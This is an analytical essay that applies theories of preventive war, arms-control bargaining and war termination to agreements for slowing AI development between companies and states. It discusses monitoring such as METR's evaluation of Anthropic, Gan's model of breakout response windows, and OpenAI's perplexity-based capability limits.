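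Two of Powell's other explanations also apply to AI developers. In the first, the shift in power happens inside a state. A faction in power may choose war because victory would help it stay in office, even if a deal would be better for the country. A chief executive who expects the board to replace anyone who slows down has a similar reason to race. In the second, peace is expensive to maintain. A state that must arm itself forever to deter an attack may prefer to try to eliminate the threat. Likewise, a developer that honors a pacing agreement may have to pay for idle chips and a full research staff in case others cheat, and at some point racing becomes cheaper.

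### Bargaining over the shift itself

Powell takes the shift in power as given, but Chadefaux asks why the rising side doesn't give up some of the power that frightens its rival. In his two-period model, two states bargain over a territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. When they can trade these resources, they never fight, no matter how large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

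In the worked example, suppose the rising side gives up enough capability that the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.46 instead of 0.3. Waiting can now be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.604 to the declining side, slightly more than it would get from war. By giving up roughly two fifths of its expected gain in strength, the rising side gets about 0.4, twice what it would get from war.

An agreement to slow AI is a bargain of this type. If a developer promises to share its winnings, its rivals have to trust it after it has won. If it accepts a limit on how far it can pull ahead, they need much less trust, because it will have less power to abuse.

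Chadefaux's historical cases include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan, France and Italy while it was on course to overtake the British navy. Carrying out the treaty meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Another case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the two superpowers bargained over missiles that would have strengthened the Soviet position once they became operational.

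The European Coal and Steel Community, created by a treaty in 1951, may be the most useful comparison. Its founders wanted to make another war between France and Germany materially impossible, so they placed the two industries that such a war would need under a common High Authority. This body could fine members but had no army to enforce its decisions. Its monitoring still gave early warning, and the rules were precise enough that a member that kept breaking them could hardly claim it was an accident. Germany's economy could also keep growing, which the Treaty of Versailles had made harder. Advanced chips might serve the same purpose as coal and steel in an AI agreement, since developers need many of them and outsiders can count them more easily than ideas.

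Chadefaux adds that there must be many more cases than historians can see, because rising states often hold back quietly when they expect a hostile response. That is plausible, but it means that an absence of visible bargains counts as evidence for the theory. The named cases show that rivals can bargain over power, but not that they usually succeed.

Chadefaux is frank about what can prevent such bargains, and most of it applies to AI:

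- **Knowledge.** A state can scrap a ship, but it can't hand over its experience or forget what it knows. Chadefaux replies that knowledge only brings power in combination with material resources, so a state can compensate by giving up more of those. In one of his formulas, if knowledge and material count equally, a side that doubles its knowledge has to halve its material resources to stay at the same level. By this logic a fixed cap on computing power would not keep AI capability fixed. The cap would have to fall as training methods improved.
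- **Lumpy capabilities.** Some capabilities come all at once, like a first nuclear weapon. The rising side may then have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable side itself.
- **Benefits that are also power.** China might not accept slower economic growth just to reassure its neighbors. A developer's revenue pays for its next data center, so a limit that reassured its rivals could also cost it the income it was racing for.
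- **Third parties.** A state that disarms to satisfy one neighbor becomes weaker against all the others. If OpenAI slowed down to reassure Anthropic, it would lose ground to Google as well, and American companies that slowed down together would lose ground to Chinese ones.
- **Politics at home.** In 1930 an assailant tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, whose signature on a follow-up naval treaty many on the right regarded as treason. A successor may also abandon what an earlier leader agreed to, and a new government or chief executive could do the same to an AI agreement.

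The bargain also has to be hard to reverse, which I think is the most serious problem for AI. The ships that the Americans destroyed in the 1920s would have taken years to replace. A developer that pauses training keeps its chips, researchers and unfinished models, and might resume within hours. If so, it has given up very little power, and its pause is closer to an ordinary promise. The slowdown transfers real power only if the developer forgoes something that would take time to acquire, such as new chips or data centers.

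The other side must also be able to see what has changed. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarizes joint work with Alexandre Debs, which found that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in arms. If rivals can see that decision perfectly, peace holds, because the state knows that arming would provoke an attack and so doesn't try. AI developers lose that protection when they hide advances from one another.

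### Does AI shift power that far?

This argument assumes that a lead in AI would greatly change what each side could win. It also assumes that fighting settles the dispute, since in Powell's model the winner keeps the prize forever. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that the usual account of preventive war never explains how fighting would solve the commitment problem. The same question applies to racing, because a state has little reason to race for a decisive advantage if none is available.

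Fearon argued in 2025, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that AI will not let a country escape the threat of a rival's nuclear weapons. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder still with decoys and random movements. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into a city.

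Fearon uses North Korea to show how little other advantages count against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear program, and an invasion would be extremely dangerous. Fearon concludes that even if AI made one country vastly richer, that country could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more.

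Fearon meant this to apply to superintelligence as well as to lesser systems, so rapid progress since he wrote does not by itself refute it. He allowed some exceptions. Better targeting could help a state seize territory that its rival considers less than vital, and it could help China disable American forces in the region early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon had no answer to AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thought this fanciful. He also expected that states would need time to rebuild any nuclear forces that AI had made vulnerable, and might run new risks while they did so.

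Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume, is more worried about that interval. During the Cold War, the superpowers had a long time to develop shared ideas about deterrence and set up channels for talking to each other. Brundage argues that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information.

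Mueller's chapter shows how war could follow even if Fearon is right about the weapons. This could happen if leaders believe advocates who expect AI to provide irresistible weapons, invulnerability to nuclear attack, explosive growth and the power to reprogram an enemy's politics. Mueller compares a state that expects to lose the race to develop such AI to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of desperation. Mueller also notes that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expects to make better use of the technology afterwards.

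Fearon has the stronger argument about what AI could physically do, because an untested attack on hidden weapons is still difficult for a more intelligent attacker. But in Powell's model the declining side acts on its forecast. If leaders in Washington or Beijing believe that second place means subjugation, they will behave as if their chance were about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3. Persuading them otherwise would ease the commitment problem without limiting any AI system. Wealth, influence and conventional military strength would still be at stake. States care about these a great deal, but they have often bargained over them.

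### Does a company's lead last?

Fearon's argument offers no comfort to companies, whose position depends on whether a lead in AI lasts or soon spreads to everyone else.

Brundage's evidence from 2025 suggests that leads have been short. Decisions about training and releasing models were changing the competitive balance over weeks and months, not years. Leading developers were also far from being able to stop capable states from stealing their work, and Brundage expected that, by default, other countries would not be far behind the United States. By Karpf's account, the order of the leading companies has also changed, with Anthropic overtaking OpenAI.

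Slowing down can still be dangerous for a company that can expect to catch up. In Powell's model, a lead that lasts for one period is as dangerous as a permanent one if the leader can use that period to win for good. A leading AI company might do something irreversible before its rivals catch up, such as drawing away a competitor's investors, signing long contracts for most of the available chips, or using its models to improve their successors so quickly that the gap starts to widen. Brundage's observations are weak evidence against that last possibility because they come from a time when AI contributed less to AI research.

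If leads stay temporary, a company that slows down risks some months of profit, which it may well accept for the sake of safety. But no ordinary promise from a rival will persuade it to slow down if one good quarter can decide the race. Rules that keep chips and investment available to companies that have fallen behind could therefore make a limit on how fast companies develop AI much easier to accept.

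## Secret advances, monitoring and the time to respond

A rival that can see a decision to arm can usually deter it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) also analyzes the case where the rival can't see it. A state may then arm in secret, hoping to finish before anyone can respond. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so war can break out even when the state isn't arming.

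The equivalent danger in an AI agreement is a breakout, in which one developer violates the agreement with an advance meant to give it a decisive lead before the other side can respond. A developer that suspects a breakout may resume racing even if its rival has kept its word, so a false rumor could end the agreement just as a real breach could.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspection is the obvious remedy for secrecy. A state can't easily prove how hard it would fight, but it can let inspectors count its missiles. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore doubt that fear of cheating alone explains why states so seldom agree to limit their arms. They argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors who come to count a base's missiles also learn how to attack it.

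In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period a secret build-up succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out discounting, a deal deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here *S* is the two sides' joint gain from the deal, which is the most a cheater can lose. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them. If secret arming is likely to succeed quickly or would greatly change the balance of power, τ has to be high.

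But τ can also be too high. If monitoring reveals enough about a state's weaknesses, its rival will do better by attacking or outbuilding it than by keeping the deal, and so can't credibly promise to keep it. Monitoring meant to solve one commitment problem may therefore create another. When no level of monitoring is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides can't make a deal.

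Coe and Vaynman also found that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats is in the same position as one that arms openly without a deal. By that logic, a developer able to break out within a week would be no more dangerous under a perfectly monitored agreement than without one.

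Iraq shows what can happen when monitoring reveals more than whether a state is complying. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002 that Iraq was pursuing such weapons, and the United States invaded the next year. Coe and Vaynman point out that the agencies' conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq was so good at hiding things that a lack of evidence seemed normal.

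The trade-off is milder for some activities than others. Coe and Vaynman compare making the material for nuclear bombs with turning it into weapons. Making the material takes a few large plants and a lot of time. Turning it into weapons is a small, quick process that looks like ordinary explosives testing and can take place on any of many military bases, where inspectors would also see much that is unrelated to it.

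Some parts of AI development are easier to monitor than others. A large data center is hard to hide, and an inspector can count its chips without learning much about how the company uses them. But a new training method may exist only in some code and a few researchers' heads. To find it, an inspector would have to read the experiment records, which are among the things a company least wants a competitor to see.

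### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Anthropic faced this trade-off in 2026, when it let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration.

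According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". That fear is reasonable and arguably public-spirited, since a recipe for faster AI research would make the race worse. But outsiders such as OpenAI and Google could see little of the supporting evidence, so they had to take METR's word for its conclusion.

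METR's assessment was still more useful than Anthropic's alone. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A competitor that saw only the public version could not have known how close the judgement was.

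An outside evaluator can make the trade-off less severe because it sees a company's secrets but would not profit from them. For a pacing agreement, though, the evaluator would need the right to tell the other parties whether a company had broken a limit, even if that company wanted the information redacted. METR kept a limited version of this right, under which it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

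Measuring the rate of progress may be the harder problem. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. Its estimate from its main benchmark index was 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but this fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If an agreement had limited each company to 1.5 times its old rate of progress, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying, even after eleven weeks inside the company.

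### How much monitoring is enough

Imperfect monitoring can deter cheating, but only if it works fast enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) calculates how quickly monitoring must work for a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both agree to stop capability research and continue safety research, but either could secretly break the agreement.

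| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 for each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 for each |

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler ones. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and the two split control evenly unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Racing is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0, and waiting while the other side breaks out is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan chose all these numbers as an illustration and had no evidence of how much governments value survival or control.

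Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0. Suppose instead that they pay for monitoring that uncovers a breakout at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months a country has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. If the monitors find the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own program and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would give that country only 0.6.

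The chance that a breakout goes undetected for the whole window is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0)e<sup>−*mw*</sup>,

which means that *m* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*. The 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is. With a window of 12 months, the countries need about 0.032 findings per month, which gives a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time.

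Such a low chance is enough because a cheater gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. A cheater that tried anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government worried about a rival that was reckless or misjudged its chances would want that success rate to be much lower. Lowering it to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings per month.

Neither country would accept that much monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and in Gan's example monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring at that rate deters a breakout only if the response window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months.

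Even a longer window doesn't guarantee the agreement. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does best by advancing, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Cooperation is possible when Gan's condition holds, but the countries would still have to trust each other enough to choose it.

### Why the window shrinks

At the start of Gan's pause, the follower is only six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. This is because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less to learn from the leader, so it has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own slower research.

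The pause freezes both countries' capabilities but not their computing power, which doubles every six months. In the model, four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that breaks out after 24 months therefore initially does its own research four times as fast as it would have at the start of the pause. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74, rather than to 3, because ideas from the leader spread no faster than before.

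| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation can last at most until month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months.

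In Powell's model, a promise loses its value because the balance of power is about to shift, whereas in Gan's the visible balance stays the same. Two countries could test each other's AI models for eighteen months and find no change, even as the time available to respond fell by about 40 percent.

The agreement also fails when continuing it would do a lot of good. In Gan's simulations, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause with safety research, and 7 percent after 24 months. These figures assume that the danger ends once one country safely finishes developing the most advanced AI, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is 79 percent even after a 24-month pause.

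### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
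| The leader would win 55 percent of control in an open race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute | It can't start |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | It can't start |
| The countries are equal, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. In Gan's model, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. This raises the value of cooperation to 2.6, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. Checking the safety research would add to monitoring costs, but the agreement still lasts longer than before if those costs rise by less than 27 percent.

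The agreement ends sooner when the leader's position is better, because a follower that expects only 45 percent of control gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to break out. Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If growing compute shortened that window too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

The model assumes that compute keeps growing, but an agreement could try to change that. If the countries also stopped adding chips, the catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months. They would give up a lot by doing this, because the same chips serve customers. Better research methods could also still make a breakout faster.

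The dates depend heavily on Gan's choices. Gan also tried replacing the chosen risks with those from the simulations, in which a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that detected a breakout would rather keep waiting than join that race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible at once, but cooperation is worth so little extra that it lasts only until month 0.1. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast. The shrinking of the window is a more robust result, since it happens in every variant that starts with one.

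The model also counts overtaking the leader as a decisive success. But if the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader only temporarily, and the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. Such a breakout benefits the follower only if it can do something valuable while it is ahead.

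### Companies a few months apart

Gan writes about countries, but the result looks worse for companies, whose leads have often lasted only weeks or months. Suppose one company is six months behind another, has as much compute, and relies entirely on its own research. By Gan's formula, it catches up in 4.4 months, a window too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring costs half as much, the companies can start an agreement, but it could last only about five months. With a three-month gap, the window is about 2.6 months at the start, and the monitoring cost would have to fall by more than 60 percent for an agreement to begin.

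METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 2.6 months. An evaluator who arrived on the day of a breakout and worked at that pace would finish as the time to respond ran out. Evaluators who work permanently inside the company and know what its normal research looks like could be much faster, which is a good reason to prefer them to occasional audits.

If two companies are equally advanced, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so whether they can start an agreement depends on how large a lead would be decisive. In Gan's example, they can start one only if a decisive lead would take at least 6.89 months to build.

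Companies do have some advantages that Gan's countries lack. A paused developer may be able to resume within hours, so it would lose almost none of the time it has to respond to a breach. Monitoring may also be cheap, since two and a half evaluators cost very little compared with a frontier AI developer's budget. Coe and Vaynman observe that inspection budgets are typically negligible compared with the cost of arming. The main drawback of monitoring for a company is the risk of exposing its secrets, which Gan leaves out of the calculation. An evaluator trusted to keep those secrets might reduce the burden of monitoring more than any improvement in inspection technology.

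A small gap between the leader and the laggard can even help them reach an agreement. Stafford and Trager found that when both near-term AI products and winning the race are worth a lot, a leader makes a deal only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its lead. In their proposed pact, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard stays close enough to resume racing. They argue that the pact can work even if neither side can observe the other perfectly, partly because a leader can probably hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it. This is less of a deterrent for today's AI developers, which can benefit from an unreleased model by using it in their own research.

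Closely matched rivals have more reason to make a deal, but they also have less time to catch each other breaking it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly an evaluator can recognize a breach, and recognizing one requires the parties to agree on what they are measuring.

### What could be counted

Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but the count doesn't capture improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Research speed is closer to what pacing is supposed to reduce, but it is hard to measure, as METR's wide range of estimates shows.

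In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring capability instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, so lower is better. After pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, OpenAI measures perplexity on internal computer code that it has kept out of the training data.

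overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the essay's main figures, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was choosing among the equivalent of 2.7 options and the mathematical model among 2.1. A limit on this scale would have to be precise, because small differences in the score go with large differences in what models can do.

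*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Under Pachocki's proposal, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), from The Rupture Brief, developers wouldn't cross the first limit until they could monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Their essay names no outside body that would check the limits.

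Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. The disclosure is therefore a costly signal, though a modest one. It reveals far less than the material Anthropic redacted, because knowing a model's score doesn't tell a rival how to match it.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, publishing the company's scores but arguing against relying on the measure. Each company tests its models on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable between companies. An evaluator could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

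Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that perplexity mostly misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A developer that had reached a limit on perplexity could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning without breaking the rule. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". An effective limit would therefore also have to cover what finished models can do, as measured by tests. Developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on those tests.

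Gan's problem would remain even if evaluators could measure capability perfectly. They could confirm every month that no company had crossed the limit while every company installed more chips, which would shorten the time available to respond to a breakout. Evaluators would need to count the chips too, and the agreement would have to give them less time to report a breach as the number of chips grew.

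## Settlement, exhaustion or victory: how wars end

Rivals who can't reach a deal before a fight often reach one during it. Nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop while they could still fight. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, concluded from this that fighting is part of bargaining, and that to explain war, one has to explain why states must fight before they can agree. AI developers that won't limit their speed today might likewise agree to do so after racing for a while. Whether they would depends on how the race affects them. They could learn how strong each of them is, they could lose more than the prize is worth, or one of them could get so far ahead that the others can no longer break a deal.

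### Learning by fighting

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, modeled the first possibility. Two states dispute a stream of benefits, and one of them makes an offer. If the other refuses, they fight a battle over a single military objective, then the state that refused makes the next offer. A state that captures every objective takes all the benefits, and both suffer losses in each period of fighting. When both know their chances of winning a battle, the second state accepts the first offer and they don't fight. Fighting begins when one of them doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong.

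That state can learn from battles and from its opponent's behavior in negotiations. Suppose A would win 70 percent of battles against a weak B and 40 percent against a strong one, and at first thinks the two equally likely. After one lost battle, A should put the chance that B is strong at 67 percent, and after three in a row at 89 percent. B can't easily fake these results, but luck affects them. A can learn more from B's answers to offers. If only a strong B would refuse a certain offer, one refusal convinces A that B is strong. But a weak B may also refuse in order to look strong. In Slantchev's model, offers and refusals still reveal more than battles do. Slantchev (2006) corrected an error in the original article's calculation of the uninformed state's beliefs. The error affected the article's result on how long the two sides delay agreement.

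The war ends when the two sides' expectations are so close that they would learn little from more fighting, even if neither expects defeat. If both come to think that A has a 60 percent chance of eventually winning, they can settle on that basis long before either army collapses. A weak state can also gain by starting a war it has no chance of winning. If its enemy slightly overestimates it, the weak state can fight briefly and then settle on better terms.

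Slantchev assumed that both sides keep whatever deal they make, and noted that a commitment problem could only make settlement harder. Fearon goes further in *Fighting rather than bargaining*, arguing that if a commitment problem is the only cause of a conflict, the fighting stops only when one side defeats the other or something else, such as outside intervention, makes agreements enforceable. Yet most interstate wars end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars, and not always because outsiders stepped in. So either few wars are caused by commitment problems alone, or fighting can ease such problems without destroying one of the sides.

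### Exhaustion

A war can also end when one side gives up. The standard model of this is the war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised in the 1970s to explain contests between animals. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each loses *c* per month until one quits and the other takes the prize.

Neither side can plan to quit on a known date, because the other would wait until then. In the balanced equilibrium, each quits at random, at a rate that makes its rival indifferent between quitting now and staying a little longer. Staying one more month costs *c* and brings in *V* if the rival quits during that month, so the rival's monthly rate of quitting must be *c*/*V*. Since either side can end the contest, it ends at a rate of 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/(2*c*) months on average. With *c* = 5, the average is 10 months if *V* = 100 and 100 months if *V* = 1,000,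 so a larger prize prolongs the contest.

On average the two rivals together spend *V*, the whole value of the prize. Doubling the monthly cost halves the expected length of the fight, so their expected total spending stays the same. Past losses don't bring the end closer. Rivals who have already fought for 10 months in the first example should expect another 10, because what they have spent is gone and the prize is still worth 100. The model also has equilibria in which one rival quits immediately because it is sure the other never will. A reputation for stubbornness is therefore valuable, and each side has a reason to hide how much it is suffering.

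The political scientist I. William Zartman argued instead that a conflict becomes ripe for negotiation in a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that hurts both sides and that neither expects to win. The leaders must also believe that talks could offer a way out. In a hurting stalemate, neither side still believes that the other might quit at any moment, which is the belief that keeps both sides holding out in the war of attrition.

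The usual objection is that analysts recognize a hurting stalemate only afterwards. They call the conflict ripe if talks succeed and not yet ripe if talks fail, so no outcome could count against the theory. Zartman answers that ripeness depends on what leaders perceive, and that an observer can look for signs of this in their words and actions before talks begin. This is fair in principle, but a leader who privately thinks the war can't be won has good reason to sound confident in public.

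A stalemate that badly hurts two countries may continue because it doesn't hurt the leaders who decide whether to end it. In the last 15 months of the Korean War, the front barely moved and the costs were very high, yet the two sides disagreed only about what to do with prisoners of war. Elizabeth Stanley argues in *Paths to Peace* (2009) that Stalin was benefiting from the war and kept the Chinese, who depended on Soviet aid, fighting until his death in March 1953 allowed them to make peace. In a review of two books on how wars end, Slantchev asks how Stalin could have trapped China in a war so costly to it, and suggests that Mao may have had domestic reasons to continue until President Eisenhower threatened to escalate. On either account, a leader who could have helped end the war was benefiting from it.

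Some statistical evidence supports the idea that exhaustion helps peace last. Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, studied civil wars fought since 1940 and found that those with more total deaths were less likely to restart, while those with more deaths per month were more likely to. At a given monthly rate, more total deaths means a longer war, so long wars seem to leave people less willing to resume fighting, whereas intense ones seem to leave more fear and hatred. These findings don't show whether the combatants recognized a stalemate at the time.

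### Victory

In victory, one side removes the other's ability to break a deal. Reiter (2009), in *How Wars End*, argues that a belligerent that distrusts its enemy's promises may fight on, despite mounting losses and poor odds, for an outcome in which those promises no longer matter. It can reach that outcome by annexing the enemy's territory, occupying it or replacing the enemy's government.

Reiter describes two such decisions in an article for Rorotoko, a site where scholars introduce their books. In May 1940, with France falling and the United States not yet in the war, Lord Halifax urged Churchill to negotiate with Hitler. Churchill expected Hitler to demand Britain's navy and colonies, after which nothing would stop him from demanding more, so he decided to keep fighting. In the summer of 1864, Lincoln appeared certain to lose the presidential election unless he made peace with the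 Confederacy and gave up the Emancipation Proclamation. He refused. Black soldiers had strengthened the Union army, and he feared that if he abandoned emancipation, the Confederacy would break any agreement and demand full independence.

By Reiter's count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended with one state annexing another or imposing a new regime on it. Slantchev points out in the review that the other three quarters are hard to explain if total victory is the only sure way to solve a commitment problem. Reiter offers several reasons why a state might stop short of it. The state may lose hope of winning, or expect the costs of fighting on to rise steeply. It may capture something, such as strategic territory, that makes the enemy less able to attack again. Or an outsider may guarantee the peace.

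Slantchev finds these reasons plausible but asks why states have to fight first, when they could foresee the rising costs, divide the strategic land or bring in the outsider without a war. This gap in the theory is encouraging for AI developers because it suggests that they can find the terms to end a race without finishing it.

Reiter also warns that total victory often isn't worth pursuing. The United States defeated the armies of Iraq and Afghanistan, then faced long insurgencies. It never trusted the Soviet Union, but deterrence kept the peace between them at a much lower cost than war. Sometimes the enemy also turns out to be less dangerous than it looked, as Iraq did.

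### Are commitment-problem wars worse?

*Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) tests whether commitment problems make wars longer and deadlier, using 103 wars between states since Napoleon's time. The median war lasted about four months, but the 10 percent that were both long and intense caused 86 percent of all battle deaths.

Weisiger could not directly measure how much leaders feared decline, so the analysis used how far the balance of power had shifted in the decade before each war as a substitute. Weisiger measured each state's power with an index of military size and spending, population, industry and energy use. The analysis also accounted for terrain, military strategy, the involvement of major powers and other factors. Weisiger then used the results to compare a war that followed a small shift (smaller than in 90 percent of cases) with one that followed a large shift (larger than in 90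 percent).

| Predicted outcome | After a small shift | After a large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under two months | About six months |
| Lasts more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Kills more than 100,000 in battle | Well under 1% | About 10% |
| One side tries a risky war of maneuver | About 5% | About 35% |
| Ends in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

When power had shifted little, more intense wars reached a settlement sooner, as we would expect if the two sides learn about each other by fighting. After large shifts, intense wars took especially long to settle. By then each side may know the other's strength well, but neither believes the other's promises.

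The evidence is good but indirect. Weisiger found a link between power shifts and destructive wars in every version of the analysis that included the usual control variables. Without controls, the link ran in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. The substitute measure also misclassifies some wars. Britain entered the Crimean War fearing how powerful Russia would become if it took Constantinople, but the index shows little change because Russia hadn't yet taken the city.

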